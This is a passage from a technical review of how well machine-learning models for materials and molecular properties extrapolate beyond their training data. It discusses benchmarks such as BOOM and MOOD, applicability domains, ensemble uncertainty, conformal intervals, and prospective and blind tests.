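However, the published binned R² values appear to be squared correlations. None is negative, even for the Regression Transformer, which generates its predictions digit by digit and sometimes misplaced the decimal point. Its RMSE for heat of formation was about 2.4 million on the extreme molecules, compared with 22 on ordinary ones, yet its binned R² was 0.18. *S1-Omni* (2026), which tests a later model on the same benchmark, also describes binned R² as a measure of correlation within the two extremes. A high value therefore doesn't rule out a constant offset or a wrong scale, so the RMSE is needed as well.

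The table gives both for some of the properties. The error ratio is the RMSE on extreme molecules divided by the RMSE on ordinary ones.

| Property | GotenNet error ratio | GotenNet binned R² | Random forest binned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrational energy at absolute zero | 1.2 | 0.999 | 0.041 |
| Spatial extent of the electrons | 1.4 | 0.998 | 0.084 |
| Heat capacity | 1.5 | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| Density | 5.1 | 0.947 | 0.021 |
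| Dipole moment (separation of charge) | 6.8 | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| HOMO–LUMO gap | 2.6 | 0.026 | 0.043 |

GotenNet extrapolated very well for the first three properties. For density, it put the extreme molecules in roughly the right order, but its errors were five times larger than usual. It failed within the tails for the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled electron level and its lowest empty one. No model did well on the gap, the two energy levels that define it or the dipole moment. *BOOM* suggests this is because the models' inputs don't explicitly describe the electrons.

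A likely reason for the successes is that vibrational energy and heat capacity tend to grow with the number of atoms, so a network that adds up contributions from the atoms can continue the trend. Other designs can also succeed. ModernBERT, a language model that reads molecules as text, had a binned R² of 0.992 for vibrational energy.

A model's in-distribution R² is a poor guide to how well it extrapolates. For vibrational energy, the random forest had an R² of 0.999 on ordinary molecules and GotenNet had 1.000, so their parity plots for those molecules would look almost identical. On the extreme molecules, GotenNet's error rose by about a quarter, while the random forest's became 20 times larger.

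### Pretraining and extra data

Chemists often start from a model already trained on a very large collection of molecules, usually by having it fill in hidden parts of each molecule's text notation. *BOOM* compares three such models with and without this pretraining. On ordinary molecules, pretraining lowered the average RMSE by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for the Regression Transformer. On extreme molecules, the RMSE barely changed, and binned R² fell by 39% for ChemBERTa and 53% for MoLFormer.

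Pretraining on a related property worked better. In a separate experiment, Chemprop, a network that represents molecules as atoms and bonds, was trained on one property and then on another. Its predictions for extreme molecules improved when the two properties were strongly correlated and got worse when the correlation was below 0.35.

*BOOM* also reports that trying 50 random settings for Chemprop lowered the error on extreme molecules by 60% for density and 50% for vibrational energy. The developers chose the best setting by its score on those same extreme test molecules, so these figures overstate the improvement a researcher would get with no extreme molecules to tune on.

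Adding some of the extreme molecules to the training data improved Chemprop's predictions for seven of eight properties, even when those molecules made up only about 4% of the data. As with the alloys, this works by turning extrapolation into interpolation, so it requires finding and measuring such molecules first.

Training larger models on more data may not be enough to make them accurate beyond the range of that data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025) examined four large networks that predict the forces on atoms, two of them trained on more than 100 million structures. Errors were 2 to 10 times larger on structures that differed from the training data in the size of the forces, the number of atoms or how the atoms were connected.

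A structure counts as out-of-distribution here if it is more than one standard deviation from the training mean. This is a mild criterion, since about a third of the training data would also meet it if the data were normally distributed. Structures with larger forces would also tend to have larger absolute errors even if the relative error stayed the same. The results are good evidence that these networks do worse on less typical structures, but weaker evidence of how they perform beyond the range of the training data.

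### Methods for predicting extreme values

Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, tried to extrapolate by predicting from differences between materials. Their method, bilinear transduction, pairs each new material with a known one, called the anchor. Writing x for the new material's inputs and a for the anchor's,

prediction = f(x − a) · g(a)

where f and g are neural networks that each produce a list of numbers. The dot means that the method multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. During training, the anchor always has a lower value than the material to be predicted, so the networks learn from steps upwards. For a new material, the method chooses an anchor whose difference from it resembles a difference seen in training.

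In the example with y = 2x, a new point at x = 12 could use x = 10 as its anchor. The training data contain many pairs whose x values differ by 2, and y is always 4 higher at the larger x. Adding 4 to the anchor's y value of 20 gives 24, whereas the nearest-neighbour model still predicts 20. This works only if a given difference in the inputs has about the same effect at the top of the range as lower down.

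Segal and colleagues held out the 5% of materials with the highest values for each of 12 properties of solids. Their method had a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than all three competing models for ten of the properties. For the resistance to compression of materials in AFLOW, a database of calculated properties, its MAE was 47 gigapascals, compared with 59 for CrabNet, the best competitor.

Averaged over the 12 properties, the method correctly identified only 18% of the held-out extreme materials, compared with 6% for CrabNet. It found none for the strength of steels. CrabNet was more accurate on ordinary materials for all 12 properties, often by a wide margin, so a chemist using the method would lose some accuracy within the known range.

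For the six AFLOW properties, Segal and colleagues searched over many settings and reported the lowest error they found on the extreme materials. This favours their method slightly, although they found that the settings made little difference. They also note that the mathematical guarantees for bilinear transduction apply to out-of-range inputs, but may not fully apply to out-of-range property values.

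Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, also tried to make better use of pretraining. They started from a network pretrained to predict energies and forces. Researchers normally retrain the whole network on the property they want, which can erase much of what it learned before. Zhang and colleagues trained it on that property while continuing to train it on energies and forces.

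They tested both approaches on eight of the *BOOM* properties. The table gives the average reduction in error compared with a network without pretraining.

| Method | Ordinary molecules | Extreme molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Usual retraining | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Retraining together with energies and forces | 17.3% | 17.1% |

The combined training had the lowest error on extreme molecules of any model compared for six of the eight properties. Its errors were still 1.7 to 7.5 times larger on extreme molecules than on ordinary ones, and for the HOMO–LUMO gap the RMSE was five times larger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the combined training "closes the generalization gap", but this refers only to the percentage improvements.

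Sugiura and Mizoguchi took three networks pretrained on molecules attached to surfaces and, without retraining them, used them to convert each crystal into a list of numbers. They then fitted a much simpler model, support vector regression, to those numbers. On the layered crystals with extreme formation energies, this gave an RMSE of 0.205 eV, compared with 0.378 eV for CGCNN.

They also returned to the 2021 alloys, training only on the 2018 alloys and reporting separate errors for new alloys with formation energies within the 2018 range and for those above it.

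| Model | RMSE, all new alloys | RMSE, within the range | RMSE, above the range | R², all new alloys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN | 0.876 | 0.332 | 2.778 | −0.112 |
| Support vector regression, standard inputs | 0.702 | 0.240 | 2.262 | 0.284 |
| Support vector regression, inputs from pretrained networks | 0.296 | 0.151 | 0.881 | 0.873 |

These errors imply that only about 9% of the new alloys were above the range, but that those alloys account for 87% of CGCNN's total squared error. The new method reduced the error in both groups. Its R² of 0.873 is also well above the 0.582 that Li and colleagues achieved with boosted trees, even though they had trained on the whole 2018 database. But the new method's RMSE was nearly six times higher for alloys above the range than for those within it.

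Sugiura and Mizoguchi overgeneralise when they argue that networks trained in the usual way are confined to the range of their training values, while simple models extend beyond it naturally. GotenNet was trained in the usual way and extrapolated almost perfectly for some properties. The support vector regression they used stops following trends far from its training data, because each training point's influence fades with distance and the prediction returns to a constant. They acknowledge that their method works only if new materials are fairly close to known ones. Their comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because they searched for its best settings but describe only one set of settings for CGCNN.

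The method's largest errors on new crystal structures were for materials whose formation energies were within the training range. Sugiura and Mizoguchi held out whole families of layered crystals from training, and graphite-based compounds stood out on the parity plot. The training data contained plenty of carbon, but graphite was the only host material in the data set with electrically neutral layers, so the model had no similar bonding to learn from.

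## Whether an out-of-distribution test is really outside the training data

A test set can contain only materials of a kind missing from the training data and still lie within the range of that data. Suppose a model describes each chemical element by its size, its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, and researchers remove every magnesium compound from the training set. The training set still includes compounds of magnesium's neighbours, such as beryllium, calcium, sodium and aluminium, and magnesium's values fall between theirs. Predicting magnesium compounds is then mostly interpolation, so a high R² on them is not evidence that the model can extrapolate.

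### Leaving out one group at a time

Some of the researchers who tested models on the 2021 alloys later studied this problem on a much larger scale. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) held out one group of materials at a time and trained models on the rest, mainly to predict formation energy. A group could be all materials that contain a certain element, all that contain an element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a certain symmetry. They built over 700 of these tasks, each with at least 200 test materials, from three databases of calculated properties (the Materials Project, JARVIS and OQMD). The models included random forests, boosted trees, the neural network ALIGNN and LLM-Prop, a language model that reads descriptions of crystals.

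In tests that left one element at a time out of the Materials Project training data, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks, and boosted trees did in 68%. The training data contained no bonds between the missing element and any other, so these scores are surprisingly high. ALIGNN still reached 0.95 to 0.97 on the missing elements when the training data left out a whole row of the periodic table, whether the fourth, fifth or sixth.

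An R² of 0.95 can still mean a large loss of accuracy. ALIGNN scored 0.996 with a random split, so if the actual values have the same spread in both test sets, a fall to 0.95 multiplies the RMSE by √(0.05/0.004), or about 3.5. For boosted trees, which started at 0.979, the factor is about 1.5. A model that reaches 0.95 may therefore be accurate enough to sort unfamiliar materials roughly, but not to distinguish them as finely as it does familiar ones.

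Crystals with new symmetries were easier to predict than crystals with new elements. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every space group left out of training. A slight distortion can move a cubic crystal into a different symmetry class, so removing all cubic crystals leaves many near-copies in the training data. Li and colleagues also grouped crystals by similarity to known structure types, which should remove more of these near-copies. ALIGNN's R² was still above 0.95 for every type they tried except one, where it was 0.86.

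### Where the models failed

The worst results were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine. Much of the error was systematic. ALIGNN predicted formation energies that were too high for hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the actual values, at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen.

Li and colleagues note that simple linear corrections can address such biases. After the best linear correction, R² would equal the squared correlation, about 0.81 for oxygen and 0.49 for hydrogen, so hydrogen compounds would still be hard to predict. A chemist would need some oxygen compounds with known energies to fit the correction, but could rank the rest using the uncorrected predictions.

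The random forest had the largest error of the five models on a random split of the Materials Project, yet it was the best or second best on all three of these elements. LLM-Prop did well on the random split but was the worst model in most tasks with an element left out. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it treats each element's symbol as a separate piece of text, with nothing to indicate that magnesium resembles calcium.

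One-hot encoding, a common way to represent elements, has the same weakness. Each element has its own input, which is 1 if the element is present and 0 otherwise. If no training compound contains magnesium, the magnesium input is always 0 and the model can't learn how a 1 should affect its prediction. In *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, Fu, Omee and Hu (2024) found that replacing this encoding with physical properties of the elements significantly improved predictions outside the training distribution, especially with small training sets. Whether a model has to extrapolate to a magnesium compound can therefore depend on how it represents elements.

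Having similar elements in the training data can matter more than having a large data set. Li and colleagues took about 1,200 structures containing only the six metals from chromium to copper in the periodic table, and left one metal at a time out of the training data. Boosted trees reached an R² between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 for a random split.

### Statistical and representational novelty

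Li and colleagues distinguish two meanings of out-of-distribution. A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute, such as the elements present, is distributed differently from the training data. It is representationally out-of-distribution if its materials, as the model represents them, lie outside the region the training data cover. All 700 tasks met the statistical definition, but many did not meet the representational one.

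To check this, they took each material's embedding, the list of numbers a trained neural network uses to represent it. For tree models, they used the input numbers instead. They reduced these lists to two dimensions with UMAP, then estimated the density of training materials at each test material's position. They counted a test material as outside the training region if the density there was below 0.001.

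| Materials left out | Database | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

The best evidence for the method comes from differences within individual test sets. The model's R² was above 0.9 for the 13% of oxygen compounds inside the region and close to 0 for the other 87%. The model did badly on hydrogen compounds overall, but its R² was 0.8 for those inside the region. It predicted magnesium compounds well overall, but its R² was much lower for the 24% outside the region than for the rest.

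Merchant and colleagues presented accurate predictions for materials with five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, as an ability that emerges in large neural networks. Li and colleagues found that 92% of these test materials were inside the training region, and the error on them was lower than on a random test set of simpler materials. The error also fell steadily as the training set grew, with no sudden improvement. This supports their conclusion that the test measured interpolation. The test is still useful for anyone who needs predictions for five-element materials, but a high score on it doesn't justify confidence in predictions for materials outside the region.

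The exact shares depend on the density threshold and on the map. Any two-dimensional map of hundreds of inputs has to distort some distances. If you flatten a hollow ball onto a table, a point from its empty centre appears to have neighbours on every side. UMAP is more sophisticated, but it can't preserve every distance either. The usual software also places a new point close to its nearest training neighbours on the map, even if all of them are far away in the original data. Authors who use a map to argue that test materials are or aren't new should therefore also check the distances in the full set of inputs.

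### When more training data makes predictions worse

More training data normally reduces the error on a random test set, and it did in these experiments. For materials outside the training region, Li and colleagues found that more data often reduced the error very little or increased it. When they increased the number of fluorine-free training materials from 100 to 100,000, ALIGNN's already large error on fluorine compounds rose further. In OQMD, increasing the hydrogen-free training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large.

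When the model was trained on only 1% of the hydrogen-free data, its errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero, but with more training data they shifted upwards and spread out. This suggests that the model relied increasingly on patterns that hold for other elements but not for hydrogen. Li and colleagues describe the effect as overfitting to the training domain but leave its root cause to future work.

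Longer training had a similar effect. The error of boosted trees on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while their error on ordinary test materials kept falling. A researcher who used a random validation set to decide when to stop would have trained long past the point where the fluorine error was lowest.

### Labels that don't mark anything new

A later benchmark shows that group labels can be an unreliable sign of novelty. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained four kinds of neural network on five materials properties and held out materials by 15 simple rules, such as "contains oxygen" or "has a cubic crystal". After dropping the smallest groups, they had 264 combinations of property, network and rule.

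In 111 of the 264, the error on the held-out materials was no higher than on ordinary test materials. For two of the properties, the resistance of crystals to compression and the formation energy of perovskites (a family of crystals with a shared formula), every network had almost the same average error on both sets of materials. The perovskite data contain so little variety that most of the rules hold out materials that barely differ from the rest.

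Yu and colleagues also compared the groups by chemical composition. In several cases where they held out the most symmetric crystals, those crystals were closer to the average of the ordinary materials than a random sample of those materials was. Being close to the average doesn't guarantee that training data are nearby, as the hollow ball shows, but it does mean the label alone was not evidence that the crystals were novel.

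They then tested whether 15 detectors could tell held-out materials from ordinary ones by their embeddings. They scored each detector by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random held-out material as more unusual than a random ordinary one. The best detector averaged 0.531, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This result need not contradict the density check by Li and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. *MOOD* penalises a detector for failing to flag a cubic crystal, even if the network predicts that crystal well. The detectors based on distance or density did better where the networks' errors had risen most, and hydrogen and oxygen are extreme cases of that kind.

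Yu and colleagues also measured how much the error falls when users discard the predictions that a detector rates as most unusual, which is closer to what users need. On a scale where 0 is discarding at random and 1 is discarding the worst predictions first, eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. So unusual embeddings tend to go with larger errors, but most of the bad predictions would remain.

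### Range, distance and density

Researchers can measure how close a new case is to the training data in several ways, which can give different results even when the model has only one input variable. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 9.

| New value | Inside the training range? | Distance to nearest training value | Dissimilarity by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.075 |
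| 6 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 9.5 | No | 0.5 | 0.625 |

A range check counts 6 as inside the training data, although there are no data near it. A distance check corrects that mistake but treats 2.5 and 9.5 alike, even though 2.5 is in a well-covered area and 9.5 has a single isolated neighbour. A density check distinguishes all three points.

The last column uses a method from Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*. It first rescales every input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then puts a small hump over each training point, which falls to zero at a fixed distance called the bandwidth, and adds up the humps to get the density at any position. The dissimilarity of a new case x is

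d = 1 − (density at x) / (highest density at any training point)

The value of d is 0 for a case in the most crowded part of the training data and 1 for a case beyond the reach of every hump. (The table omits the rescaling and uses a bandwidth of 2.) The last step is to choose a cut-off for d by comparing d with the model's errors on held-out data, including whole held-out clusters.

Schultz and colleagues tested this on four materials data sets and an artificial one, using four kinds of model. Errors generally rose with d. They counted a prediction as acceptable if its error was smaller than the average distance of the actual values from their mean. For a random forest that predicts how fast atoms diffuse through metals, the best cut-off for d kept 89% of the acceptable predictions, and 96% of the predictions it kept were acceptable. For superconductors, the best cut-off rejected no predictions,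 and 38% of them were unacceptable.

This definition of an acceptable prediction is lenient, and a stricter one makes the task much harder. When Schultz and colleagues lowered the permitted error on the artificial data to 1% of its original size, only 19% of the predictions below the new cut-off met the stricter limit. On the diffusion data, a cut-off cautious enough to ensure that 95% of accepted materials came from chemical groups similar to the training set also rejected 80% of the materials from those groups.

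*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) presents models for 33 properties, and every prediction comes with a check of whether the input is outside the training data.

Distance and density measures give an input unrelated to the target as much weight as an important one, so a material can look unusual for reasons that don't affect the prediction. Schultz and colleagues also warn that density may carry too little information when there are very many inputs.

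A network's embedding gives more weight than the raw inputs do to features that matter for its predictions, but it can omit what makes a material new. Yu and colleagues found that for three of their five properties, even a classifier trained on labelled examples couldn't tell held-out materials from ordinary ones by their embeddings. They suggest that a network can predict resistance to compression from average bond stiffness and density, so its embedding need not encode the crystal's symmetry.

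A material could also be near the training data in one good model's embeddings and far from it in another's. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, compared two large networks pretrained on atomic energies and forces. The networks differed in which atoms they placed close together, even though a predictor built on one network's embeddings worked nearly as well on the other's after a linear conversion.

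### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models and see how much their predictions for a new case differ. The models can differ in their training samples, their random starting weights or their design. With S models, the usual measure is the standard deviation of their predictions:

spread = √[ Σ (prediction of model s − average prediction)² / (S − 1) ]

A large spread is a good reason for caution, since the models can't all be right. A small spread is a weaker reason for confidence, because models that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example, with y = 2x and training points from x = 1 to 10, suppose researchers draw many random samples of ten training points, with repeats allowed, and build a nearest-neighbour model on each. Above x = 10, each model returns the largest y value in its sample, usually 20 or 18. The average prediction is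 about 19 and the spread about 1.6, however large x is, but the error of the average grows from about 5 at x = 12 to about 13 at x = 16.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, found the same problem in practice. They trained neural networks to predict energies and forces in forms of carbon such as diamond and graphite, and compared four ways of producing 100 versions of a network. They then used the networks to calculate larger-scale properties that were not in the training data, such as how a crystal's energy changes as it expands or contracts. The spread of the networks' predictions often levelled off or even shrank as their errors grew.

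*Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) reports better results from comparing networks of different designs, which are less likely to share a flaw. On OMat24, a large test set, the networks' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the error in the predicted forces. But the disagreement ranged over nearly five powers of ten, which makes the cases easier to rank, and some networks of this type train on other parts of OMat24. The result is good evidence that disagreement can find the worst predictions in a varied collection, but it doesn't establish that the same holds for a kind of material missing from every model's training data.

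### The applicability domain

Chemists who use models to predict the toxicity of compounds have dealt with this problem for decades, because regulators need to know when they can rely on a prediction. In its principles for such models, the OECD (2004) asks for each one to have "a defined domain of applicability". It explains that each model can make reliable predictions only for certain types of structure, physical properties and mechanisms of action.

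The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) defines a model's applicability domain as the range of chemical structures and responses in which the model makes predictions "with a given reliability". Regulators should normally disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside it. For a substance near the boundary, they should look at further evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar substances. The framework doesn't prescribe a method for drawing the boundary.

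Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016), in *Applicability domain*, complain that the variety of methods for defining a model's domain confuses users and makes it almost impossible to compare the domains of different models. They propose assessing separately whether the model applies to a compound, whether the individual prediction is reliable and whether it supports a clear decision.

The boundary also affects the reported accuracy because, as the OECD framework notes, a narrower domain generally gives better performance. An author could report an RMSE of 25 °C for melting points inside the domain without mentioning that 40% of the test compounds were outside it. The share of compounds inside the domain is therefore as important as the error, and the author should fix the boundary before looking at the test errors. Reporting the error outside the domain also helps. If it is no higher than the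 error inside, the boundary isn't separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

### Prediction intervals under a shift

Researchers can report a prediction as an interval, such as 100 ± 49 °C, instead of accepting or rejecting it. Conformal prediction is a popular way to calculate the interval because it comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model or the shape of the error distribution. In the simplest version, researchers set aside 99 compounds that the model hasn't used and sort its errors on them by size. The 90th smallest error becomes the half-width of every new prediction's interval.

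If the new compound comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval contains the actual value with at least that probability. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new compound could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities.

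A new chemical family breaks this condition. Suppose the errors on the 99 compounds are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 30 °C, so each interval extends about 49 °C either side of the prediction. If the model predicts amides 40 °C too low on average, and its errors on them have the same standard deviation, the intervals contain the actual melting point for only about 62% of amides. This drop would not show up in the calculation, because the interval for an amide is as wide as for any other compound.

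Uncertainty estimates based on disagreement between models have a similar problem. Schultz and colleagues rescaled the spread of their models' predictions to match the errors seen in cross-validation, and found that the resulting estimates generally became less accurate as d increased. Tests of such methods often miss this. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that an earlier comparison of uncertainty methods for materials did not include distribution shift.

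Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all cases. Boruah (2026), in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, calculated 90% intervals for the fatigue strength of 437 steels over 50 random splits. The intervals contained the actual value 91.2% of the time overall, but only 73.5% of the time for the quarter of steels with the highest predicted strength, compared with about 97% or 98% for each of the other quarters. The intervals were therefore least reliable for the steels that an engineer looking for the strongest one would consider.

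Some of the gap between the best and worst groups in such a comparison is due to chance. Each split had only about 22 test steels per quarter, and the lowest of four noisy percentages will usually be below the true value. Boruah calculated that if coverage were equal in every quarter, the worst quarter would still look 6 to 10 percentage points too low. The shortfall for the strongest steels is much larger than that, and simple conformal intervals also had uneven coverage on three of the four other data sets after the same correction.

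Calculating a separate half-width for each quarter of the predicted values largely solved the problem for the steels, with coverage between 91.5% and 92.6% in every quarter. But when Boruah divided the quarters into eighths, the coverage was again more uneven than chance would explain on three of the five data sets. The method also needs calibration data from every group, so it can't correct the intervals for amides if the calibration data contains none.

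Authors who want intervals for new chemical families can calibrate them on errors from a grouped split. These intervals will usually be wider, and their reliability depends mainly on the number of families rather than compounds.

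## Testing on data collected after the model was fixed

All the tests so far use answers that existed while the researchers were building the model. Even with a strict split, those answers can influence the choice of model. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists the results of an automated search for better models of how drugs behave in the body. On 16 of 18 tasks, the search found a change that improved the score on validation data. Eight of those 16 changes worsened the score on test data.

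If researchers record their predictions before anyone has measured the answers, they can't choose the model by its test score. This also prevents most leakage, because they can't select inputs by their correlation with unknown values or use inputs that are only available after the answer. The new cases include the changes in chemistry, instruments and laboratories that occur in real use, including changes that nobody would have thought to imitate by splitting existing data.

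Testing on data collected later can still make a model look better than it is. The new compounds may be near-copies of training compounds, which makes the test too easy if most future compounds will be less similar. A group could also record predictions from ten models and publish only the best model's results.

### Four kinds of new data

| Test | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later dataset | Researchers gather measurements published after the training data end. | They can see the answers while choosing the model and the cases. |
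| Independent laboratory's data | Researchers score the model on measurements that another laboratory made. | The answers may already be public, and differences in method between laboratories count as model error. |
| Blind challenge | Organisers keep measurements secret while entrants submit predictions. | The organisers choose the cases, and entrants may be able to tune their models to a public leaderboard. |
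| Prospective experiment | Researchers record predictions, then make the measurements. | They often measure only the most promising candidates. |

A retrospective time split imitates testing on a later dataset, but the researchers already have both halves. In a blind challenge the measurements usually exist already too, but they are kept secret from the participants so that they can't influence the models. *A computational community blind challenge on pan-coronavirus drug discovery data*, for example, used previously undisclosed measurements from an antiviral drug development programme. A prospective experiment in an independent laboratory combines the advantages of several of these tests.

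### How to run a prospective test

Suppose a company plans to make 1,000 new amides and wants to know whether it can rely on a model of their melting points. A fair test would have five steps:

1. **Freeze the model.** Save the code, weights, training data and preprocessing. Any later improvement makes it a new model, which needs new test data.
2. **Define the target population and failure.** The population here is the list of 1,000 amides. The company might decide that the model fails if its RMSE is above 40 °C, or no lower than that of copying the most similar training compound.
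3. **Record the predictions.** Store them with the baseline's predictions and any prediction intervals, under a date that nobody can change afterwards.
4. **Measure a sample that includes cases the model did not favour.** The simplest way is to draw the compounds at random from the list.
5. **Report every result.** This includes compounds that the chemists couldn't make and those that decomposed before melting, since they may differ from the rest.

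The limit for failure also determines how many compounds to measure. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, the standard error of an RMSE is about RMSE/√(2n). With 50 compounds, an RMSE of 35 °C has a 95% interval from about 28 to 42 °C, so the true value could be above the 40 °C limit. With 200 compounds, the interval narrows to between 31.5 and 38.5 °C.

### Why measuring only the top picks is misleading

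Measurements cost money, so chemists prefer to spend it on compounds they hope to use. But if they measure only the compounds with the best predictions, R² can fall sharply even though the model is as accurate as before. Suppose a model has an R² of 0.8 over all candidates, its predictions are right on average, and the predictions and errors are normally distributed. Among the 5% of candidates with the highest predictions, the variance of the predictions is only 14% of its original value. The variance of the errors is unchanged, so with the total variance set to 1,

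R² among the top picks = (0.14 × 0.8) / (0.14 × 0.8 + 0.2) ≈ 0.36

Selecting the compounds with the highest predictions can also reveal an offset that doesn't appear in the full set. Suppose each prediction equals the actual value plus random noise with the same variance as the actual values. The mean error over all compounds is zero, but a compound predicted to melt 60 °C above the mean will melt only 30 °C above it on average, because compounds with such high predictions tend to have positive noise. This offset wouldn't occur if the slope of actual on predicted values were 1, so a large offset among the selected compounds suggests that the predictions are too spread out.

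Testing only the top picks also can't show how many good compounds the model missed. *CACHE Challenge #3*, a prospective experiment on a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, invited up to 25 teams to choose 100 compounds each from a commercial catalogue. The organisers bought the compounds and tested whether they bound to the protein. Teams with at least one promising compound could then choose up to 50 close relatives of it. This is a good test of whether a method finds compounds that bind, especially if the results are compared with those of a simple method or random choice, but it isn't designed to estimate R² or RMSE over the whole catalogue.

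The choice of test compounds can similarly limit what a blind challenge shows. OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* describes one on PXR, a human protein whose activation can cause drug interactions. Entrants predict the potency of compounds that are all active on PXR, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can tell active compounds from inactive ones.

A mixed sample can serve both purposes. The company could measure the 50 amides with the highest predictions and 50 drawn at random from the other 950. It should then weight each group by its share of the list:

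MSE for the whole list = 0.05 × MSE of top picks + 0.95 × MSE of the rest

If the RMSE is 50 °C for the top picks and 30 °C for the others, the weighted overall RMSE is 31 °C. Pooling the 100 measurements without weights would give 41 °C.

### Binding affinities deposited since 2020

Near-copies in the standard benchmark for binding affinity made it hard to know how well models would do on new complexes. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2023) built a test set, BDB2020+, from complexes deposited since 2020. They matched each affinity to a published three-dimensional structure, required the aligned parts of the protein sequences to match exactly, and ended up with 115 usable complexes. Because new experiments often involve familiar proteins or drugs, they also removed complexes too similar to the training data. The set therefore represents unfamiliar complexes better than it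 represents the average new deposit.

Four models were tested before and after retraining on cleaned data with less similarity between the training and test sets. AutoDock Vina is an older scoring formula with six adjustable weights, and RF-Score is a random forest that counts pairs of nearby atoms. IGN is a neural network that uses the structure of the protein-ligand complex, while DeepDTA uses only the protein's sequence and a text version of the ligand. An error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) corresponds to roughly a factor of ten in binding strength.

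| Model | RMSE before → after (kcal/mol) | Correlation before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IGN | 1.62 → 1.38 | 0.41 → 0.54 |
| RF-Score | 1.80 → 1.61 | 0.36 → 0.51 |
| DeepDTA | 1.98 → 1.72 | 0.18 → 0.26 |
| AutoDock Vina | 3.31 → 2.10 | 0.23 → 0.29 |

Retraining improved every model on both measures. Li and colleagues credit the new split for making the training data more diverse, but they also cleaned the data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

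The table doesn't include a baseline that always guesses the mean affinity, but its numbers put an upper limit on that baseline's RMSE. R² is never higher than the squared correlation, which is 0.29 for the retrained IGN. That model's RMSE of 1.38 therefore implies that the affinities have a standard deviation of at most 1.38/√(1 − 0.29), or about 1.64. The baseline's RMSE equals this standard deviation. So even after retraining, RF-Score was at best slightly better than the baseline, and DeepDTA and AutoDock Vina were worse. All four could still help with ranking, since their correlations were positive.

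On the much larger test set from the older database, the retrained RF-Score had a higher RMSE (2.10) but also a higher correlation. This is again an effect of range, since the affinities in that set span 12 powers of ten, compared with six in BDB2020+.

BDB2020+ is a later dataset, but it isn't a blind test because the affinities were public when Li and colleagues did their work. They trained the models from several random starting points and used the BDB2020+ scores to choose which versions to test on two other proteins. They also tested the chosen versions on computer-predicted structures of the same BDB2020+ complexes, so the scores on those structures are slightly optimistic.

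### A blind challenge on drug properties

In the ExpansionRx–OpenADMET challenge of 2025–2026, entrants predicted nine properties that affect how a drug moves through the body. The data came from a company's drug projects and included about 25,000 measurements of more than 7,000 compounds. Entrants could follow their scores on a live leaderboard, but Collaborative Drug Discovery's *ExpansionRx–OpenADMET Blind Challenge* (2025) says that a held-out test split would decide the final ranking. The held-out split matters because more than 370 teams took part, and anyone who sees a score after each attempt can tune a model to it.

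One of the top teams had already tested its model with time splits. For LogD, which measures how a compound divides between oil and water, the model's R² was about 0.9 in those tests and about 0.75 on the blind data, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026). If both test sets had the same spread, the RMSE rose by a factor of √(0.25/0.10), or about 1.6. But R² could fall by the same amount with no increase in error if the standard deviation of the blind values was 37% smaller. Differences between the laboratories' measurement methods probably contributed to the fall too.

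This is one team's result, so it doesn't show how much a typical entrant's score fell. The average fall may well have been larger, because a team whose model did unusually badly on the blind data was unlikely to finish near the top.

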